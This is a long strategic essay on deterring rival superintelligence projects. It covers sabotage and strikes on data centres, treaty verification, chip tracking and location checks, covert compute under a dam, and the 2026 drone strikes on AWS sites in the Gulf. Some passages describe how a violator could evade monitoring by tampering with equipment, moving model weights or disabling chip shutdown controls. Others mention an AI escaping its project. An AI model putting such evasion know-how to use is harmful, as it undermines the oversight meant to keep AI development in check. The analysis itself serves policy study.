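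### Whether a government would risk war

Deterrence theorists distinguish between denial, which persuades a state that a forbidden project will fail, and punishment, which persuades it that the retaliation will outweigh the benefits even if the project succeeds. MAIM begins as denial, since sabotage is supposed to stop the project. According to the MIRI essay, the threat may be too weak if sabotage only delays the project, because a chance at world dominance is worth a few lost months. The deterring state would then also have to threaten punishment, in the form of attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment, so MAIM would become more dangerous as sabotage became less effective.

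The owner of a data centre can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American warning to show that vague threats can work. If they do, the 2018 warning should also discourage China from sabotaging American data centres. The RAND paper adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

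Current norms also discourage an attack, because most people see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as the stakes become clear, but the history of nuclear weapons gives only mixed support for this. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but never did, and nobody attacked North Korea to stop it from building a bomb.

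Delaney puts rough numbers on MAIM's prediction, treating China as the state that falls behind. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. In that case, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The chance that all three happen is

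0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

So he thinks MAIM has about a one-in-four chance of working as its proponents describe. The same guesses imply another figure, the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.17.

Such a confrontation might still end without a war, but on these numbers two in five serious attacks would fail to produce the stalemate that is supposed to justify them. Delaney also thinks attacks on data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, when there would be less peace to preserve.

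### The CNAS report and the headlines about bombing

Until 2026, most writing on attacks against data centres came from people worried about AI risk. *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's August 2026 paper for CNAS, brought the subject to a wider audience. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and considers four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, which is the red-line problem again. He also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to find valuable tasks for it and do them at a reasonable cost.

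One of the report's nine main recommendations is that American policymakers run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. One reason to hold the exercise is that participants might decide in advance that a strike would be a terrible idea. Other recommendations include opening diplomatic channels on AI with China and preparing to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

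Stokes reportedly went further at an online event. In *Quick Luddite Notes*, the blogger ludditus reproduces the opening of a *South China Morning Post* story about the event. According to the newspaper, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the NSA should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, such as espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. This goes beyond an exercise because it would prepare for a possible decision to attack, but it is not a call for bombing.

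Much of the coverage ignored these distinctions. Wilkins opened his article by mocking a plan to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presented the advice as a proposal to attack. The OECD states that entries do not represent its official views. The headlines had some basis, since Stokes wants Washington to study strikes as one of its options. But a Chinese official who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that an influential American think tank wanted a war, and misunderstandings of this kind are a central concern of the RAND paper.

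### Data centres as hostages

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately exposed data centres would still be dangerous. They would be valuable hostages, and in a crisis each side might be tempted to seize or sabotage them, or to destroy them hastily after a false alarm. He calls this "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure, a term from nuclear strategy for the temptation to fire weapons before an enemy can destroy them. Plan A should reduce some of these dangers, because its treaty would provide agreed rules and inspections.

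If Washington expected China to seize America's data centres in Mongolia within days during a crisis over Taiwan, it could begin a forbidden training run while it still had the chips, or copy its model weights to a safer place. It could also destroy China's data centres in Canada before China acted. Beijing would know this and have a reason to act sooner. The deal could collapse even though neither government had wanted to break it.

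The comparison with nuclear missiles has limits. Exposed missiles tempt an enemy to shoot first because destroying them removes the owner's means of retaliation. The owner of a data centre usually would not need it to retaliate. China could still stop sending codes to American chips after losing its own data centres, so the United States would gain less by striking first. The temptation to seize a data centre could be stronger, because the attacker would add the captured chips to its own compute if the staff failed to destroy them in time. If armed forces came to depend on AI running in these data centres, destroying them would disarm the owner, and the nuclear comparison would fit much better.

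Friedman also doubts that the two governments would sign. Beijing would be attracted by access to American research and time for Chinese companies to catch up, but Washington would object to those terms. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections would not help, because the disagreement is about who gains from the agreement rather than who might cheat.

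### Davidson's three challenges

In his critique for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks what would happen if the treaty existed and someone broke it. On the estimates given earlier, the accumulated compute would leave only about two weeks to respond in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

The other side would have to detect the violation quickly, and even a few days might be too slow. Davidson expects a careful violator to tamper with the monitoring equipment, start the explosion in secret and keep copying its weights and discoveries to other sites. By the time its rival destroyed the data centres, the violator might already have what it needed to win the race to rebuild. It could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes that developers everywhere train their AI systems to refuse such work, though he admits this would be tricky because the people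 improving the monitoring need to study the same weaknesses.

To make violations easier to detect, Kokotajlo suggests that data centres publish records of their research as it happens, so that rival companies, scientists and foreign governments could all check them. He told 80,000 Hours that developers might otherwise do forbidden work between monthly audits, or persuade a few officials that a dangerous experiment was harmless. Publication should work well against a developer that openly tests the limits of the rules, but less well against the violator Davidson describes, who would falsify the records.

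Davidson's next objection is that the compute may be hard to destroy in time. A violator could disrupt its rival's armed forces, fly in troops to defend its data centres and secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips. Destroying the compute would be harder still with more than two AI powers. For example, if the United States relied on China to destroy some of Europe's data centres, China and Europe could carry out an intelligence explosion together and the United States would be unable to stop it.

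Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy the compute might choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because the forbidden act is itself an attack, so fear of retaliation keeps the United States from launching nuclear weapons at Russia. Under MACD, the violation is a computing project and the attack is the punishment for it. If the United States started a forbidden intelligence explosion, China would have to decide whether to destroy American data centres. It would know that the United States would then destroy China's, and fear of that retaliation would protect the United States from punishment.

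If China attacked, both countries would lose their new data centres, whereas if it did nothing, both would keep them and race. An attack would bring certain, immediate losses to Chinese companies and citizens to prevent a disaster that might never happen. It would not help China win the race either, since the United States might already have moved its weights, and China would be left with a smaller share of the world's compute. Davidson concludes that China would attack only if its leaders were firmly convinced that a fast explosion could end in AI taking over. The same would be true of American leaders if China broke the deal, and he doubts that such a conviction would survive new presidents and shifts in public opinion.

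Businesses would also resist. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. He expects the lobbying against destroying most of the physical economy to be vastly stronger.

Nuclear deterrence has a related weakness, because a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by retaliating. But that country also has little left to lose, whereas a government deciding whether to punish a violation under MACD would still have an intact economy at stake.

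### An illustration of the choice

Suppose that a government attacks only if the chance of success, *p*, multiplied by the expected harm prevented, *H*, is greater than its own loss, *L*. Let everything the government values be worth 100 points. If it thinks that the rival's project has a probability *q* of ruining everything, the expected harm is 100*q*, and it attacks only if

*q* > *L* / (100*p*).

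The table shows how likely ruin would have to be to justify an attack. The figures are invented for illustration and assume that *L* grows from 2 points to 40 as the economy comes to depend on AI.

| Period | Loss from attacking (*L*) | Chance of ruin needed if *p* = 0.8 | Chance of ruin needed if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030s | 2 | More than 2.5% | More than 5% |
| Mid-2030s | 8 | More than 10% | More than 20% |
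| 2040 | 40 | More than 50% | No chance is high enough |

At first, a government would attack to prevent even a small risk of ruin, but by 2040 it would tolerate a project that it thought had a 40 per cent chance of causing ruin. The last column shows how Davidson's three challenges reinforce one another. Slow detection or a well-defended data centre makes an attack less likely to succeed, and a government that expects to fail has less reason to try.

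But more compute also makes an intelligence explosion faster and probably harder to control, so a government that understood this would assign a higher *q* in 2040 than in 2031. The threat would remain believable only if leaders' fear of AI grew at least as fast as their dependence on it.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "the costs are definitely huge, but that's good," because they would keep governments from using the threat in ordinary quarrels. He thinks that the more frightening a project is, the less likely anyone is to attempt it, because other countries would be more willing to stop it.

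He also describes how the threat might fail. After several quiet years, the United States elects a president who is enthusiastic about AI. Researchers have made real progress on safety, and some American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are not sure, but they think things will probably turn out well, and they may be "too chicken to blow up the data centres". The United States doubts that they will attack and goes ahead.

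Kokotajlo thinks even this would be much better than today's situation. The world would have had years to study the problem and criticise the companies' arguments. If other governments still chose not to attack, they must have thought the remaining risks of losing control of the AI and of American domination were fairly low.

That inference is reasonable for the early years of the deal but weaker later on. A decision not to attack shows only that a government thinks the risk is less bad than the consequences of attacking. In the illustration, that risk could be below 2.5 per cent in the early 2030s or almost 50 per cent in 2040. Plan A would itself have made those consequences worse by letting the economy become heavily dependent on data centres the rival could destroy.

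### Fewer data centres, or automatic retaliation

Davidson would prefer to stop the cost from growing. He would start by banning new data centres and chip factories while software slowly improved. Governments would then stay near the top row of the illustration, and an explosion would be slower if the deal broke down.

One problem with his proposal is that algorithms leak more easily than chips, so a covert project could benefit from the software that declared developers produced. Davidson suggests improving security, favouring algorithms that work only with enormous numbers of chips, and designing chips and software so closely together that the software would run badly on other hardware. Kokotajlo worries that scarce compute would push developers towards AI that doesn't reason in readable words. Davidson replies that people will eventually have to learn to make such systems safe, and could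 do so with help from earlier AI that is easier to check.

The choice also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone has little reason to care if it happens 100 times faster. But if the risk is 10 per cent because a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, a plan that builds up huge amounts of compute could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

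Davidson's other suggestion is to leave the compute in place and remove governments' hesitation to attack it. As the stock of chips grew, governments would let highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres on detecting a breach, without human approval. A violator could no longer hope that its rival would hold back. But nobody could stop an attack triggered by a faulty sensor, and false alarms are among the dangers Friedman warns about. Governments would also have to install the system in calm times and resist switching it off in a crisis.

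Automatic bombing would conflict with what both governments have recently said. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

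Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that these statements are not a treaty and that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The codes that Plan A would use to keep chips running might be easier to reconcile with the statements. If an official had to approve each new code, the chips would stop whenever that official did nothing, and no machine would have launched an attack. An AI system that withheld the codes on its own would be harder to justify. It could shut down much of a rival's economy without a physical attack, and the rival might well regard that as a major military action.

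### What the sceptics would do instead

Friedman would begin with small agreements. The two countries could notify each other about large projects, allow limited inspections of declared civilian data centres, use common methods to test AI systems for a few catastrophic abilities, and set up crisis hotlines. They could also promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and Washington could relax some export controls in return for Chinese cooperation. He wants concessions that either side can reverse, outside arbitration of disputes, notice periods for withdrawal, and domestic laws that would survive a change of leader. This process might eventually lead to Plan A. A small agreement would also do less damage if it failed, because neither country would have left its economy open to attack by the other. But if superintelligence is only a few years away, as Kokotajlo believes, it might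 arrive before a gradual process had got beyond these first agreements.

The MIRI essay proposes keeping the threat of attack but applying it much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments can observe factories and buildings more easily than progress towards automated research, and they would have years to respond instead of weeks. Such a rule would stop anyone from developing advanced AI, so the world would also have to wait for its benefits.

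Mazarr, at RAND, rejects the threat itself. Peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, and he thinks MAIM would reverse that logic by making first strikes an accepted policy. He proposes that China and the United States formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse and defend its own AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, also proposes deterring conflict through a more resilient AI industry.

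Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment at which one country can dominate the others. If he is right, a lagging state has little reason to panic and a promise not to attack is easy to keep. If AI research speeds up as suddenly as Hendrycks and Kokotajlo fear, states would be most tempted to break the promise just when the hidden and defended data centres were hardest to stop. Mazarr's advice is also hard to combine with Friedman's. A government that hides and scatters its data centres has less to show a foreign inspector, and its rival has less reason to believe that the inspector has seen everything.

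## Whether the computing power that matters can be found

Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse AI infrastructure makes sense only if a state can keep computing power out of sight. MAIM and Plan A both assume that states mostly can't. A rival can use satellites to find a large data centre quite reliably, but it is harder to count the chips inside and find out what they are doing.

### Finding the building

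An H100 chip uses about 0.7 kilowatts. Its share of the server, the network and the cooling brings that to about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW, or 140 megawatts.

About 117,000 average American homes use that much. The substation and outdoor cooling equipment that such a site needs are conspicuous from above.

These signs are fainter at smaller sites. Notes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, estimate how hard it would be to find sites of different sizes. The table adds the power each site would need.

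| H100 chips | Power | American homes using as much | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 117,000 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 12,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1,200 | Unclear |
| Below 100 | Under 140 kW | Under 120 | Possibly quite difficult |

The drafters think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large sites are and could confirm the list in days or weeks. They expect their limit of 16 chips to be hard to enforce. Both are informed guesses that nobody has tested with a trial search. To find small clusters, the drafters would rely on each government's powers at home: compulsory registration, sales records, police investigations and interviews with technicians who know how to build data centres.

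Epoch AI has shown that a private group can find data centres and estimate their power from commercial satellite pictures and public documents. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts looked for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, counting the units and fans and working out how much heat these can remove. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

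Epoch AI believes that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some errors are larger. When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model gave a power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

When the database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 of the largest American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI concentrates on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts that together hold a lot of compute, so owners are not necessarily hiding the rest.

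Governments have better satellites than Epoch AI, as well as informants and intercepted messages. Companies also pay for this kind of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions SemiAnalysis, a private firm that sells its own satellite-based estimates. Epoch AI has also studied a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China, according to its *AI data centers*. Chinese substations often stand inside plain rectangular buildings, but the cables coming out of them are still visible.

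Most of the sites in the database belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits or made little effort to hide them. Epoch AI's success in finding them is therefore weaker evidence that it could find a site that a government wants to hide. Even some ordinary data centres are hard to recognise. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

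### Counting the chips

Analysts can estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing its power by the power each chip needs, but any error in the power estimate carries over to the chip count. If they estimate 100,000 H100s from pictures, an error of a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range from about 71,000 to 140,000, and one estimate in five will be further off than that. An owner could add 20,000 chips to a declared site and a foreign analyst might see nothing unusual.

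As chips become more efficient, the same amount of compute produces less heat and is easier to hide. On Epoch AI's figures, the computing equipment at Colossus 2 uses about 0.84 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.2 kilowatts for actual H100s.

Inspectors would therefore have to count from records. The manufacturers know how many AI chips they have made, and Nvidia and its distributors know who bought them. If a country declares fewer chips than its buyers received, after allowing for broken ones, some are missing. This works only if the records show each chip's final owner, and because of smuggling they often don't.

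Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 of these. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner (2026) cites another estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

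Trade records have obvious gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, followed 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a per cent of the difference between the two countries' figures. Investigators can evidently reconstruct some deals, but they are far from accounting for all of them.

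Honest counts made from outside can also be wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, this had inflated its estimate of the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent. Inspectors with access to company accounts should count more accurately, but a million H100-equivalents would be plenty for a covert project.

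### Checking where a chip is

A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

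Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. If a chip answers a server in the city within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A cheat can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows, so a fast answer is good evidence as long as nobody has extracted the chip's key. A slow answer proves little, because internet cables rarely run straight and busy equipment adds delays. In practice the method is better at confirming a country or region than at finding a building.

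This makes location checks useful for declared chips. They can't find a chip whose owner has disconnected it from the internet, although an owner who was required to keep it connected would have to explain the disconnection. Older chips may need new software or hardware first. The treaty drafters cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand tampering by a capable state. They think technicians could refit chips sooner, in one or two years, if inspectors are already tracking them.

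American policy on chip location checks is unsettled. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. Later that year Nvidia developed optional software to estimate a chip's location from signal delays. In October 2026 Tavenner wrote that policymakers increasingly saw location checks as a good option, while asking how practical and expensive they would be. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a wider choice for Washington between bargaining with China over chip controls and enforcing them strictly.

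The government has tried the simpler method of putting tracking devices in shipments of AI chips, according to a Reuters report summarised in Gizmodo's *U.S. Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting American Chips*. Such a tracker can expose a smuggling route but is useless once somebody throws away the packaging. Evidence may also turn up much later. In November 2026 researchers found traces of restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces suggest that the developer used the chips but don't show where the chips are.

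### How much a state could hide

Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to Alexander's outline of the method on Astral Codex Ten, most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest to their owners through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Past smuggling makes 98.5 per cent look optimistic. Epoch AI's April correction implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the time. Smugglers had probably taken 660,000 to China, which would be 3.3 per cent of that total, and even the lowest estimate, 290,000, would be nearly 1.5 per cent. But those chips got past American export officers, who could not inspect Chinese companies, whereas Plan A would give inspectors access on both sides. The chips already smuggled will also matter less as the total grows. If the world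 has 200 million H100-equivalents in early 2029, as in the scenario, 660,000 would be a third of one per cent.

Alexander's statement that the United States could be sure of at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips is probably too strong, because the project's detailed estimate of what China could hide is a share of the *world's* AI compute, not of China's. A reader quotes that estimate under *Additional research for Plan A*, a July 2026 post by Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors. If China competently diverted chips for a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, a range given with 80 per cent confidence. On the figures in Davidson's critique, China would hold only about 8 per cent of the world's chips at the time of the deal, so the hidden amount would equal between 1 and 18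 per cent of China's own stock. Alexander's figure could still be right if most of the hidden chips came from elsewhere.

The reader puts the middle estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2. Plan A's side replies that this figure does not yet account for the chance that somebody detects the project later. Larsen says the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

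In one branch of the scenario, China builds a covert project beneath a hydroelectric station, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the computing equipment would draw about 420 megawatts. A large dam would help hide the project, because the power need not cross the public grid and the river can carry away the heat. Some signs would remain. Workers would have to dig out the halls and install the chips, hundreds of people would know about the project, and the station would send less electricity to the grid than expected from the flow of water.

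The treaty drafters consider any site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, so a dam site with five times as many would severely test their view. China could instead spread the chips over 50 sites of 10,000 each. Each site would be less conspicuous, but one careless contractor or defector at any of them could give the project away. The draft treaty encourages exposure by protecting whistleblowers and letting parties demand inspections of suspicious places.

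Plan A gives such a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that China would not find it worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might cheat anyway, since the deal would slow American AI even if the project never succeeded. That is a fair point about motive, but if China expected getting caught to end the deal, cheating would put the American slowdown at risk for a small chance of winning.

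### Progress that no satellite can see

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks that even a perfect count of chips could mislead a government. In AI Frontiers, he argues that MAIM depends too much on watching compute, chips and data centres. Decisive progress might come from a new algorithm, a new model design or a way of learning from less data, none of which would change how a data centre looks from outside.

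His main example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials and investors in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less than its American competitors and credited its results partly to better algorithms. It reported training the underlying model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. A site with that many chips would need about 3 megawatts. On the treaty drafters' scale, it falls between the sites that agencies can probably find and those they are unsure of finding.

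R1 is good evidence that a rival's hardware is a poor guide to the quality of its models. It is weaker evidence that a small project could gain a decisive lead, because R1 only brought DeepSeek close to the leading American developers. DeepSeek also released the model publicly, which a covert project would not do.

Arnold describes two mistakes that poor information could cause. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. Or its spies might miss a new model design until China had already won. A government that attacks on weaker evidence will miss fewer real threats but attack more harmless projects.

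The search is harder because a breakthrough might come before analysts understood the signs of it, and because a spy service would have to watch at least a dozen American companies that develop leading models, some at several sites. China might also spread false reports that its AI was behind.

Arnold doubts that the AI inspectors proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues would arrive in time, because such tools may not exist until AI progress has passed the dangerous point. He suggests tracking more indicators, including researchers and energy use, and agreeing on clearer thresholds for action. He still thinks MAIM could work if governments fixed these problems.

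His objection is strongest against MAIM without inspections, because a government would then have to guess what a rival's chips are doing before deciding whether to attack. A treaty can avoid part of that guesswork by banning undeclared clusters above the limit whatever they are computing, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does. An inspector who finds one doesn't have to understand its code. At declared sites, inspectors would still need to know how the owner used the chips, and giving them enough access to find out could expose secrets.

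### Whether a small hidden project could catch up

Plan A responds to fears about covert algorithmic progress by arguing that research itself takes compute, and a hidden project would have too little. In its scenario, developers are using about 100 million H100-equivalents for AI research in early 2029, while the covert project has 500,000. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

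A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that the leading developer has 20 million H100-equivalents and would need one year of racing to reach superintelligence. The covert project has a fortieth of that compute. By the estimate used earlier, in which ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, the covert project would take

5^(log₁₀ 40) ≈ 13 years.

If better algorithms made each of its chips ten times as productive, it would have the equivalent of a quarter of the leader's original compute, and the same work would take 5^(log₁₀ 4), or about 2.6 years. The 20 million is an assumption, and the rule may not hold for such small projects. But the result depends heavily on how many new algorithms the hidden researchers can obtain, and Plan A would publish a great deal of research.

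In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

These figures measure the cost of running finished models. They reflect cheaper chips, better software, price competition and smaller models trained on the answers of larger ones. A small model may be cheap to run only because somebody first spent heavily on training a large one. The 13-fold figure therefore does not show that *training* a model of a given ability takes 13 times less compute each year, or that a covert project could make the next advance by itself.

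The distinction greatly affects how long detection would keep working. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100s today. The table shows when it would fit on fewer chips if the compute needed fell 13-fold a year or, for comparison, threefold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fits on 10,000 chips | Fits on 1,000 chips | Fits on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 11 months | 1.8 years | 3.4 years |
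| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8 years |

At the faster rate, a run that satellites could easily find would move into the uncertain range in under two years. At the slower rate, this would take about four years, or longer if the two governments managed to restrain research. Alexander accepts that this puts a time limit on Plan A. He thinks that once somebody can train a dangerous AI on the sort of computer a university owns, rivals will no longer be able to rely on a deal without trusting each other. He would use easy ways to slow this down, but suspects that stopping it completely would take authoritarian-looking controls or a general economic slowdown.

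The 13-fold fall matters for a covert project that has already stolen or trained a capable model, because automated research consists largely of running such models. If the trend continued, a state with 1 per cent of the world's compute could, after about 1.8 years, run as many AI researchers of a fixed ability as the whole world could at the start. Declared developers would benefit from the same efficiency gains and would still have 99 times as much compute. The hidden project would remain far behind them but might become able to do something catastrophic. The reply that it "would stay behind" is therefore a good answer to the fear that China or the United States would win by cheating, but a poor one to the fear of losing control of an AI, since an AI that escapes from the second-best project could be just as dangerous.

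Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued over a more extreme case, in which somebody publishes a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI runs on modest hardware. One wanted governments to allow research to be shared only among people with security clearances, while keeping Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm and could each run it secretly. A third thought the danger was small because, by their estimate, about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, limits on chips also slow the discovery of better algorithms, but the estimate is one reader's guess. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, though it was open to stricter rules if governments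 wanted them.

An early agreement would leave a covert project with more research to do on its few chips. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, Plan A's side replies that covert projects look manageable if the deal starts a year before AI can fully automate coding, but much more worrying if it starts once an intelligence explosion is well under way.

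## Whether an attack would stop an AI project

Finding a rival's data centre does little for a government unless it can also delay the project for long enough to matter. The best evidence on how long damage lasts comes from the Gulf, where Iranian drones damaged three working data centres in March 2026. Amazon was still trying to repair them six months later.

### The Gulf strikes

On 1 March, just after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that by the next day AWS had said drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

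Accounts of the third site, in Bahrain, differ. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, counts it among the sites that drones or missiles struck. AWS's notice, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, says the strike was "in close proximity" to the building. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the damage to debris. Debris from a near miss probably caused the damage, because that would fit both the AWS and RUSI accounts, and AWS had staff on the spot.

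AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires. Its network should cope with the loss of a building. Each region has at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another, and if one zone fails, the others take over its work. In the UAE, two of the three zones failed together. The third kept running and took on their load, according to DroneXL (2026), but days later AWS was still limiting how many new machines customers could start because it did not have enough working servers. AWS first advised customers to use the healthy zone, but by 2 March it was telling them to move their work out of the Middle East.

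Banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software across the region suffered outages. Chan describes the disruption as local and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures, which had caused outages around the world, but Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, describes regional and global disruption. A software fault can spread to every site that runs the same program, but engineers can usually correct it much faster than they can rebuild a power supply.

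Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and meant to reveal the part such sites played in American military and intelligence work. Kahn reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS. AWS would not comment on the Iranian statement, and it is not known whether the strikes interrupted any military computing. RUSI's researchers think it highly unlikely that Iran knew what the machines were doing. They suggest that Iran may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, use up its neighbours' air defences and make ordinary people feel the war. A few weeks of disruption can achieve all of those aims, but stopping an AI project requires a much longer disruption.

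### How long the sites stayed down

On 3 March Amazon expected the recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 30 April it estimated that recovery would take several months. Tom's Hardware reported that some customers' programs were still running normally in the UAE at that point, but AWS said the region could not reliably support them.

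On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore anything customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what AWS designs its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

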